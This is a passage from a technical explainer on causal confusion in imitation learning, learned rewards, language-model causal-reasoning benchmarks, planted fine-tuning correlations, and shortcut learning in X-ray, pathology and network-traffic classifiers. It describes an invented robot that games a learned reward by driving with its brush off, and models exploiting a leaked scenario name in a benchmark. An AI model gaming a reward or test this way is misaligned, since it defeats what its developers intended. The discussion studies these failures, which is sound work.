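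They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

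The network with history predicted the recordings better than the one without it, but drove worse on every measure. This result is consistent with causal confusion, though the experiment did not establish which part of the history the network misused.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to search for the inputs the expert really used. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it can act on any subset. They then let the network drive with different subsets and record the total reward for each run. In an invented example with two inputs, the average rewards might be:

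| | Brake light hidden | Brake light visible |
|---|---|---|
| Road hidden | 0 | 10 |
| Road visible | 100 | 30 |

Showing the road raises the reward by 60 on average, and showing the light lowers it by 30, so the method keeps the road and drops the light. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for 30 inputs. The method avoids trying every subset by using linear regression to estimate one effect per input, although this can give wrong results if two inputs are useful only in combination.

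In the two control tasks, this method found the correct inputs and performed almost as well as a network without the misleading input after tens of trial runs. For Pong and the other games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. The method matched the unconfounded network in two of the three games and outperformed the confounded network in the third.

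A second version of the method uses the expert's answers in place of the reward. The network still acts on different subsets of its inputs to collect situations, and the expert then says what to do in those where the subsets lead to the most different actions. This worked in the control tasks with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator has reached. It did not work in the Atari games, which De Haan and colleagues suggest is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's own reward.

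Both versions need inputs that represent the causes and the distractions separately. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task by rotating them, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The same confusion can enter through the reward. When a task is hard to score by formula, developers can show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. A common choice makes the probability of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B equal to

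1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the learned reward. The agent then trains to make r as high as possible.

Consider an invented cleaning robot that removes one gram of dust for every metre it travels. People prefer the clips in which it removes more dust. But in these clips distance predicts their choices just as well, so the comparisons can't tell a reward for dust from a reward for distance. Gradient descent from zero would give the two features equal weight. After training on that reward, the robot might discover that it can drive around with its brush off:

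| Behaviour | Dust removed | Distance | Learned reward (average of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean carefully | 8 g | 8 m | 8 |
| Drive with the brush off | 0 g | 20 m | 10 |

A driving agent trained by imitation drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, but training on a learned reward pushes an agent towards the situations where the reward is most wrong. The learned reward could still be highly accurate on new comparisons of the old clips, so that test would not reveal the problem.

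People shown the robot's new behaviour would prefer careful cleaning. To predict that answer, the model must give dust more than 1.5 times the weight of distance. A single comparison sets only this minimum, so the developer would need to repeat the process as the robot finds other ways to raise its reward.

### Whether scale reduces causal confusion

Trial runs and questions to experts are expensive, so it matters whether larger networks and more recordings would be enough without them. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger networks and more recordings help. The researchers trained networks of up to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play.

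Yue and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that resembles the brake-light example. The agent has to respond to an obstacle, but its inputs also include the previous state of the brake light. They report that a linear rule can solve the task, but gradient descent did not find that rule when training a linear network. Deeper, non-linear networks learned the causal rule faster, and more training data also helped.

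The invented driving record suggests why. The obstacle predicts braking correctly in all 1,200 frames, while the old brake light predicts it wrongly in 2. The causal rule therefore has the lower training loss, but only those 2 frames favor it. More data includes more such frames, and a network that is easier to train can make better use of them.

Nobody knows the true cause of each key press in the games, so *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* uses a rigorous measure of causality in the toy task but only an approximate score for the large models. That score rose with model size and amount of training. In a separate comparison, human judges generally rated the largest of four models the best player. Better play is weaker evidence of causal reasoning, since a larger network may also recognize what is on the screen more accurately.

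These models receive their own previous actions as input, the same information that misled the networks of de Haan and colleagues. Yue and colleagues found it useful because without it the model acted continuously, whereas people often pause or hold one direction for several seconds. Removing every input that can cause confusion may therefore also remove information needed to play well.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result for ordinary imitation. In one of its tasks, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant must cross a windy maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The imitator does not, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls. Methods without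 causal adjustment had success rates close to 0%.

A simplified calculation shows how the loss encourages this. Suppose the ant's direction varies with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the wind shifts the compass by 20 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Ignoring other inputs, the best estimate of the ant's direction changes by 0.8 degrees for each degree of change in the compass reading.

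| | Average squared error, original wind | Average squared error, wind reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the compass | 80 | 1,104 |
| Ignore the compass | 400 | 400 |

More demonstrations in the original wind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.8. But if the wind's average effect changed by less than about 22 degrees, using the compass would still give the smaller error.

Tagor and colleagues use a causal graph of the task, which they assume is known, to choose inputs. For each action, they look for a set of observed variables that blocks every non-causal path between the action and success. This set includes the ant's position, joint angles and speeds but not the compass. They search only a window of recent steps because checking the whole history of a long task is impractical.

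Choosing the right inputs was not enough in long tasks. Two earlier causal methods, one based on behaviour cloning and the other on adversarial training (GAIL), achieved these success rates relative to the expert:

| Task | Approximate steps in a successful run | Causal behaviour cloning | Causal GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 300 | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Ant, large maze | 700 | 71.2% | 13.1% |
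| Humanoid, medium maze | More than 1,000 | 30.8% | 0% |

Small errors can accumulate until a cloned policy reaches places that the demonstrations never covered. If the risk of failure per step were constant, a success rate of 88.9% over 300 steps would fall to about 76% over 700 and 68% over 1,000. These rates are close to the large ant maze result but far above the humanoid result, so task length probably explains only part of the humanoid's failures.

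The new methods combine the same choice of inputs with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. One of them gives a reward of 1 to each step in the expert's recordings and 0 to each step of the imitator's own, so the agent learns to return to situations the expert would reach. Tagor and colleagues report that their methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. The causal graph gave these methods an important advantage over the ordinary ones because it identified which input to discard.

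The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of confounding. In the brake-light task, the network's input includes the obstacle that causes the expert to brake, and using it gives the lowest training loss. Scale helps the network learn to brake for the obstacle. In the maze, the imitator's input omits the ant's direction, and using the compass lowers the training loss. Better training can therefore strengthen the imitator's reliance on the compass, unless the direction can be inferred from the other inputs.

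Recordings of human players probably contain both kinds. A player may turn because an enemy appears on screen or because of a sound, but Yue and colleagues' models receive images and text without audio. Their results support using larger networks when the cause is visible, but they don't justify the broader claim on the project's page that scale is a robust solution for game-playing agents in general. Training networks of increasing size on the maze demonstrations, with the ant's direction still hidden, would test that claim more directly.

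## Tests of language models on causal questions

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers can question it in words instead of watching how it acts in a simulated world. Their tests address three separate questions:

- Does the model answer causal questions correctly?
- Do its correct answers depend on a surface pattern in the questions?
- Does further training, known as fine-tuning, give the model new spurious habits?

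### Causes from stated correlations

Jin and colleagues introduced an early test, Corr2Cause, in 2023. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim necessarily follows. Suppose there are no hidden common causes, A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent. Only the graph A→B←C fits, so A must cause B. If A and C instead correlate but become independent once B is known, A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C all fit. A causes B only in the first graph, so that claim does not necessarily follow.

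*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that a model must therefore recover every graph that fits the statements. The benchmark was still in use in May 2026, when *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) described it as aiming to separate causal inference from the recall of everyday facts.

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) cites F1 scores of 29.1 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning and 92.0 for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, both 2023 models. But fine-tuned models did far worse when researchers renamed the variables. Renaming doesn't change the causal problem, so those models had learned something about names or phrasing.

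In Roy and Parbhoo's own method, the language model only answers yes-or-no questions about the effects of interventions, and an ordinary program uses the answers to choose between graphs. They report that this method matched the fine-tuned score without any training. They also built a version of the test with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in it is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%.

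One paper offers a proof that fine-tuning can't teach a model to judge whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations, but the proof's main example is flawed. The paper pairs a chain with a fork that produces the same stated correlations, and claims that the two need opposite answers. Under the benchmark's rule, a claim must hold in every causal graph that fits the stated correlations, so the answer to a given claim is the same for the chain and the fork.

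### Statistical traps in data

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models tables of data instead of stated correlations. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 records each. It groups 15 challenges into six categories:

| Category | Example of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Confounding and spurious associations | A trend reverses within subgroups |
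| Interventions and experiments | Patients chose their own treatment |
| Counterfactuals | Predicting a patient's result under another dose |
| Mediation | Something else affects both the intermediate step and the outcome |
| Causal discovery | Deciding which of two correlated variables is the cause |
| Generalisation | An effect differs in a new population |

One confounding item involves age, a drug and recovery. The drug seems to help overall but harms patients in each age group, the reverse of the invented hospital. The following numbers, also invented, would produce this pattern:

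| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Old | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 72 (72%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

A model that compares the totals would recommend the drug. To get full marks, a model has to identify age as the confounder and the totals as misleading, and report the effect within each group. It gets partial marks if it identifies the discrepancy but doesn't adjust correctly, and none if it relies on the totals.

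Each item has five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest version identifies the confounder and asks whether Simpson's paradox, the term for this kind of reversal, is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

GPT-4o graded the answers, and Du and colleagues converted the points to a percentage of the maximum. They compared two conditions. In one, the model answered directly from the raw data. In the other, it wrote code to analyse the data and then interpreted the results. The scores were:

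| Model | Confounding, direct | Confounding, with code | All categories, direct | All categories, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 62% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 47% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 26% | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 33% | 26% | 29% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
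| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 12% | 18% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 5% | 14% | 8% |

Writing code helped most with generalisation, where it raised the average score across the ten models by about 14 points, followed by confounding, at about 8 points. It lowered the scores of the weakest models because their programs often failed to run. When these models had one chance to correct their code, they scored about the same as when they answered directly. The newest models in the table, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, so it does not show what current models can do.

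Removing the hints had a larger effect than removing the code. o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest without code, and from 57% to 33% with code. Some of this fall may reflect incomplete answers, since several scoring guides give marks for confidence intervals and other details that the harder versions don't request.

Three doctoral students in statistics regraded 150 answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score. This difference is large for a single answer, since the average direct score was only 23%, but random grading errors would largely cancel over many answers.

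Du and colleagues also tested whether models rely on a surface pattern. They gave three models data on a drink that was either beneficial or harmful and named it either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right twice, so only changing the name revealed that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were relying on it.

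### A game with hidden causes

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets language models run experiments, whereas CausalPitfalls gives them fixed data. The language model designs a drone by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven components, and a hidden structural causal model determines which drones survive. The language model can fly up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits a final design and a short report explaining it. The game tests that design on 1,000 drones.

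The 14 scenarios belong to two families. In Antenna Trap, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, while bad weather can destroy the antenna. The player sees damage only on drones that return, and many of those have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes the drone easier to find, even though it seems sensible given the damage. The misleading pattern comes from sample selection, and the hidden weather is also a confounder.

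In Deployment Zone Trap, the confounder is a hidden mission zone that determines both a drone's altitude and its exposure to electromagnetic interference. The interference destroys drones, so altitude correlates with survival without affecting it. Some scenarios also add measurement error to the player's readings.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max. The table compares three of the models with simple strategies. The results date from July 2026.

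| Strategy or model | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Submit the initial design | 49.0% |
| Choose a random design | 52.0% |
| Protect every component equally | 52.7% |
| Fly ten random designs, then ask a model to analyse them | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best model | 68.0% |
| Best possible design | 78–85%, depending on the family |

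More reasoning did not clearly help. GPT-5.5 scored 67.8% on its high reasoning setting and 65.4% on its highest. A coding-agent framework raised survival by an average of 6.9 points for the five models that used it. Removing the selection bias from the data raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%.

Some of the difficulty is statistical. If a player tests ten designs on 20 drones each, and every design has a true survival rate of 70%, the observed rates will typically vary by about 10 points. The best of the ten will show a rate of about 85% by luck alone, so a player who picks it may choose a design that is no better than the others.

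Three language models graded the reports for understanding, and 11 of the 16 available points were for causal reasoning. Only 5–7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. In Antenna Trap, designs with higher survival tended to have better explanations, and the average score on one causal criterion rose from 0.05 in the lowest survival band to 0.42 in the highest. In Deployment Zone Trap, causal scores stayed near zero in every band, and the only two sessions to reach the highest band both scored zero.

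A player could achieve high drone survival by trial and error without finding the correct explanation. It could lower the antenna's protection, see more drones return, and choose the right setting without working out that the antenna reveals the drone's position. Players also sometimes abandoned good settings they had found this way. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the antenna's protection to 5, within the optimal range, and 70% of the drones survived, but it then submitted a design with a setting of 10. Something similar happened in about 10% of Antenna Trap sessions.

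A correct explanation seemed to help with the final design. Among sessions with survival rates of 75–85% in the trial flights, those that met all the causal criteria did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the rest did 4.5 points worse. But few sessions met the criteria, and the graders agreed only moderately on which ones did. A short report may also omit part of what a model worked out.

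In an early version of the game, the software revealed the scenario's name, which gave models a different shortcut. Chen and colleagues found the name in the reports of 13 models, and access to it raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials. For GLM-5.1, survival rose from 66% to 94%. The 94% rate is above the best possible rate given for either family, so the name alone can't explain the whole gain. The main results come from a corrected version.

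### Questions generated from causal models

Researchers can produce new test questions automatically from random structural causal models. A program usually works as follows:

1. Draw a causal graph and choose the equations or probabilities that link its variables.
2. Choose a question, such as what would happen under an intervention.
3. Calculate the correct answer from the equations.
4. Express the model and the question in words or computer code.

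For the invented hospital, the program might generate a question that includes the share of patients who are severely ill and each group's recovery rates with and without the drug. The language model then has to work out whether giving everyone the drug would increase recovery. Adjusting for severity shows that it would, so the correct answer is yes. The program can generate new questions for each test, so the model can't have memorised them.

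The same method can supply training data. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, had language models write structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. Most of the training programs used meaningless four-letter names, so general knowledge could not help. A simple program might contain these equations:

- zorp := u₁
- mavi := zorp + u₂
- kelt := 2 × mavi + u₃

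Suppose zorp is 1, mavi is 3 and kelt is 7. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in this case if, for example, zorp had been 4. The observed values imply that u₂ is 2 and u₃ is 1. If those stay fixed and zorp is set to 4, mavi becomes 6 and kelt becomes 13. The model has to give the value of every variable, so it is less likely to get the answer right by guessing.

Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on its own correct solutions. They began with programs of two variables and moved up to four, six and eight. This worked better than training only on the smallest or largest programs, and accuracy also rose with the number of questions. They then tested it on new programs with up to ten variables:

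| Model | Meaningless names | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong, the scores can understate how often the models get individual values right. If errors were independent and the test had equal numbers of programs of each size from one to ten variables, a model that got each value right 60% of the time would score about 15%, and one that got each value right 82% of the time would score about 39%.

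The gain was smaller with medical terms, where the untrained Qwen3-4B did better than the trained model. Training on code also improved answers to questions in ordinary language and to questions from independent benchmarks. But every question supplied the equations, so these results concern calculating with known causes rather than discovering causes from correlations. Astorga and colleagues caution that a model may transfer to new settings without having learned fully invariant causal mechanisms.

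### Patterns left by the question generator

A generator can produce new questions that follow the same patterns as old ones. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues examined this problem in CLADDER, a generator that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. CLADDER produces ten types of yes-or-no question about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Clarke and colleagues did not test CauSim, but their checks show other possible explanations for a rise in accuracy.

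Researchers found that many CLADDER questions about treatment effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This rule would fail for the invented hospital, where treated patients recover less often even though the drug helps. In another type of question, the wording alone determines the answer, and the question generator does not use the correlation it prints.

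Clarke and colleagues then made five checks.

One simple baseline is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was trained on surface features such as question length, certain phrases and a few of the probabilities, and had no representation of the causal graph. The table compares it with two models from 2026 on CLADDER and on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions.

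| Model | CLADDER, all types | CLADDER, deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |

The forest's overall score shows that a model can score 85% on CLADDER without causal reasoning. But the forest did no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under rules with no randomness. Both models scored above 93% on these questions with reasoning switched on, so the forest's features cannot explain all of their success.

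Before fine-tuning on the generator's questions, four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B) scored between 52% and 64%. All exceeded 80% after 2,000 training questions and 94% after 16,000, and they improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes. Clarke and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the models learned surface patterns, since they would expect larger models to learn causal reasoning faster. The model in the CauSim result also improved after training on generated questions, so improvement alone isn't enough to tell whether a model learned surface patterns or causal reasoning.

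**Removing essential information.** Deleting the background conditions, the description of the causal graph, or both lowered the accuracy of five commercial models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With some or all of the given probabilities deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, even though the remaining text no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer.

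A model forced to answer yes or no could still make an informed guess from the remaining numbers or everyday knowledge, and some CLADDER answers never depended on the numbers. These results therefore show that a model can answer correctly without doing the full calculation, but not that models skip the calculation when they have the information to do it.

**Removing single words or parts of words.** For one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, the model was right only 8% of the time before any deletion. GPT-5.2's average accuracy on this type of question was 75% without its reasoning mode and 99% with it, so small changes in wording may affect the model much less when it reasons at length.

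Nine configurations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, where chance is 50%. The random forest scored 79.1%, and the four open models fine-tuned on 4,000 CLADDER questions scored 59–72%.

Commercial models that did well on CLADDER did not do well on similar questions in CounterBench, although they should have if they had learned a general method. The forest did well on both using only surface features. Better scores on an independent benchmark, which Astorga and colleagues offer as evidence for CauSim, can therefore come from patterns that two benchmarks share. But if the commercial models had learned the same patterns as the forest or the fine-tuned models, they too should have scored above chance on CounterBench.

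Clarke and colleagues argue that commercial models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The questions have been public since 2023, and newer models score higher. However, newer models are also more capable in general, and nobody outside the companies can check what text the models were trained on. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on newly generated questions as on the published ones, so memorising individual questions probably doesn't explain its score, but it may still have learned the generator's patterns.

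CauSim is less exposed to the simplest CLADDER shortcuts because it asks for every variable's value instead of a yes or no. A similar deletion test would help show whether the trained model follows the equations. If it does, deleting an equation that the answer depends on should sharply reduce its accuracy. Training a simple model on surface features of the same programs would show how well patterns in the code alone predict the answers.

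### Correlations planted in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new spurious habit. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a Scale AI study, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted spurious correlations. They fine-tuned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) on maths problems, questions about a passage and writing tasks with rules to follow.

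The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from individual answers marked as good or bad.

The researchers planted two kinds of correlation. In "feature ambiguity", the good answers contain something irrelevant that the bad ones lack, such as a date. In "distributional narrowness", the training examples cover only a small part of the task. For example, every maths answer might lie between 1 and 5. They did this by adding a final step to the problems, such as dividing a total of 20 cards by 20.

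They applied each pattern to either 10% or 90% of the training examples, then tested the models on a wider range of questions. Nine patterns, three models, three methods and two levels produced 162 fine-tuned models. The table shows average accuracy across the three models, first at the 10% level and then at the 90% level.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain certain words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
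| Maths: all answers between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Passage: good answers contain certain words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Passage: good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Passage: answers always late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Passage: the good response is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
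| Writing: answers use a three-word vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

The other two writing tasks are uninformative because most models scored close to zero at both levels. Among the rest, accuracy dropped most after training on "no answer", which gives the model a wrong response to copy for most questions. Irrelevant words and dates barely changed accuracy.

Unchanged accuracy does not show that the models ignored the irrelevant words and dates, because a model could add unnecessary dates more often and still answer correctly. Counting how often each model included a date when the question did not call for one would have tested this directly.

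Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are often more robust in maths, while SFT holds up better on questions about a passage. But these differences in accuracy already existed at the 10% level. On the passage questions, the methods rank differently when judged by how much they lost between levels. With the "no answer" pattern, SFT lost 36 points and DPO lost about 3. The study also didn't compare these models with ones fine-tuned on clean data, so the results don't show how much harm the 10% level did.

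Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. With the "no answer" pattern, SFT reduced the 70B model's accuracy from 47% to 7%, a larger drop than in either smaller model. With KTO, the 70B model lost 3 points while the 8B model lost 23.

The training settings also differed between methods. SFT went through the data three times, while DPO and KTO went through it once. SFT's learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. SFT's larger drops may therefore come partly from more intensive training on the planted pattern. Isolating the effect of the method would require a comparison with matched settings.

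## Spurious correlations found in real data

Real datasets, such as chest X-ray archives and recordings of network traffic, contain no planted correlation of known strength. If researchers suspect that a model relies on a spurious feature, they can test the model at a new site, compare its results within subgroups, remove or alter the suspected feature, or audit the data before training. These methods examine different properties of the model or its data.

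### Testing at a new site

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on new images from all three.

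They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Ties count as half, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test images | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Network | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Ranking by hospital alone | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai only | Network | 0.805 |
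| NIH only | Network | 0.733 |
| Indiana | Network | 0.815 |

The hospital an image came from is a strong clue to pneumonia in the mixed data. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86, without using any information about the lungs. The network could also have used this clue, since a second network identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9% of images from these two sites.

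The network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but this was still slightly higher than its AUC at either training hospital by itself. The fall therefore seems to come mainly from losing the advantage of telling hospitals apart, rather than from recognising pneumonia less well. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

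To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues drew samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Every sample had 10,000 patients from each site and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed images. When the rates were 9% and 1%, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.71. Uneven rates of about this size raised the network's score on the mixed images but not in Indiana. The experiment in effect added a correlation between hospital and pneumonia to real X-rays, which makes it better evidence about the cause than the original drop in the network's score.

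A test at a new site can show that a model's performance does not transfer, but it cannot by itself show why. Patients at Mount Sinai were on average 16 years older than those at the NIH. People labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software extracted the other labels from doctors' reports. A model that performs well at a new site may still rely on a spurious correlation, because the new site may share it.

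DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined another shortcut, digital watermarks on X-ray images, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that researchers found this shortcut by manual inspection, which is slow and depends on somebody thinking to look.

### Comparing results within subgroups

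Researchers can also hold a suspected confounder fixed and see whether the model still works. Dawood and colleagues did this in a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, studying networks that predict cancer biomarkers from ordinary microscope images of tissue. Biomarkers here are molecular features of a tumour, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Detecting them normally requires a molecular test.

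The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026) reports an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) gives the exact number of patients as 8,221.

One example concerns mutations in the BRAF gene, which often occur in colorectal tumours that also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A network could learn to recognise the effects of MSI on the tissue and use them to predict BRAF. The following invented numbers show how well that could work:

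| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours with MSI | 100 | 100 |
| Tumours without MSI | 40 | 760 |

A network that detects only MSI, and does so perfectly, has an AUC of 0.80 for BRAF across all 1,000 tumours. Within either row, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every tumour the same score. The distinction affects patients because "confusing the two would misguide treatment selection", as Dawood and colleagues say in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, which quotes them.

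In the real data, accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), according to the University of Warwick. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. For some biomarkers, the networks had accuracy scores of just over 80%, compared with around 75% for a prediction from grade alone, so they added little to what pathologists already record. The falls within subgroups are more direct evidence that the networks rely on related features, because two methods can reach similar accuracy without both using grade.

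Even those falls have more than one possible explanation. If a mutation makes a tumour more abnormal, grade is partly an effect of that mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal. Adjusting for birthweight causes a similar problem when estimating the harm from smoking in pregnancy. Subgroups also contain fewer patients, which makes their scores less certain. Researchers can form them only from recorded variables.

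Other researchers are more optimistic about these tools. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, concludes that the studies support the idea that tissue images contain molecular information. Both findings can be true, because an image may reveal a tumour's general molecular type without revealing which mutation it has. A network might then help doctors decide which patients to test first, but they would still need the molecular test to know the BRAF result.

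### Removing or altering a feature

Changing the suspected feature tests a model's reliance on it more directly. Network traffic suits this approach because each packet of data starts with a header made of separate fields, and a researcher can blank one field without affecting the rest. Encryption hides a packet's contents, so a classifier relies heavily on the header to identify the app or malware that sent the packet.

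Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets for header fields that might act as shortcuts. They ranked the fields by adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E)

I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. H is the uncertainty in the field or the label, and E is the mutual information expected by chance. Without the correction for chance, a field with a different random value in every packet would seem to predict the label perfectly.

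The researchers then used their knowledge of networks to sort the high-scoring fields into three types:

- **Identifiers** include network addresses and the name of the server. If each app in a dataset used its own server, the address would give the app away.
- **Absolute counters and timestamps** depend on when a session began. The differences between successive values are more meaningful and can show, for example, the length of a packet.
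- **Environmental fields** reflect network conditions more than the app. Window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, is an example.

To check window size, Wang and colleagues compared the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured the change in each field's distribution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for data length.

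They also set fields to zero and measured the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained traffic classifier. Sequence numbers, in the fourth column, are counters that keep packets in order.

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports zeroed | Sequence numbers zeroed | Server name zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
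| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
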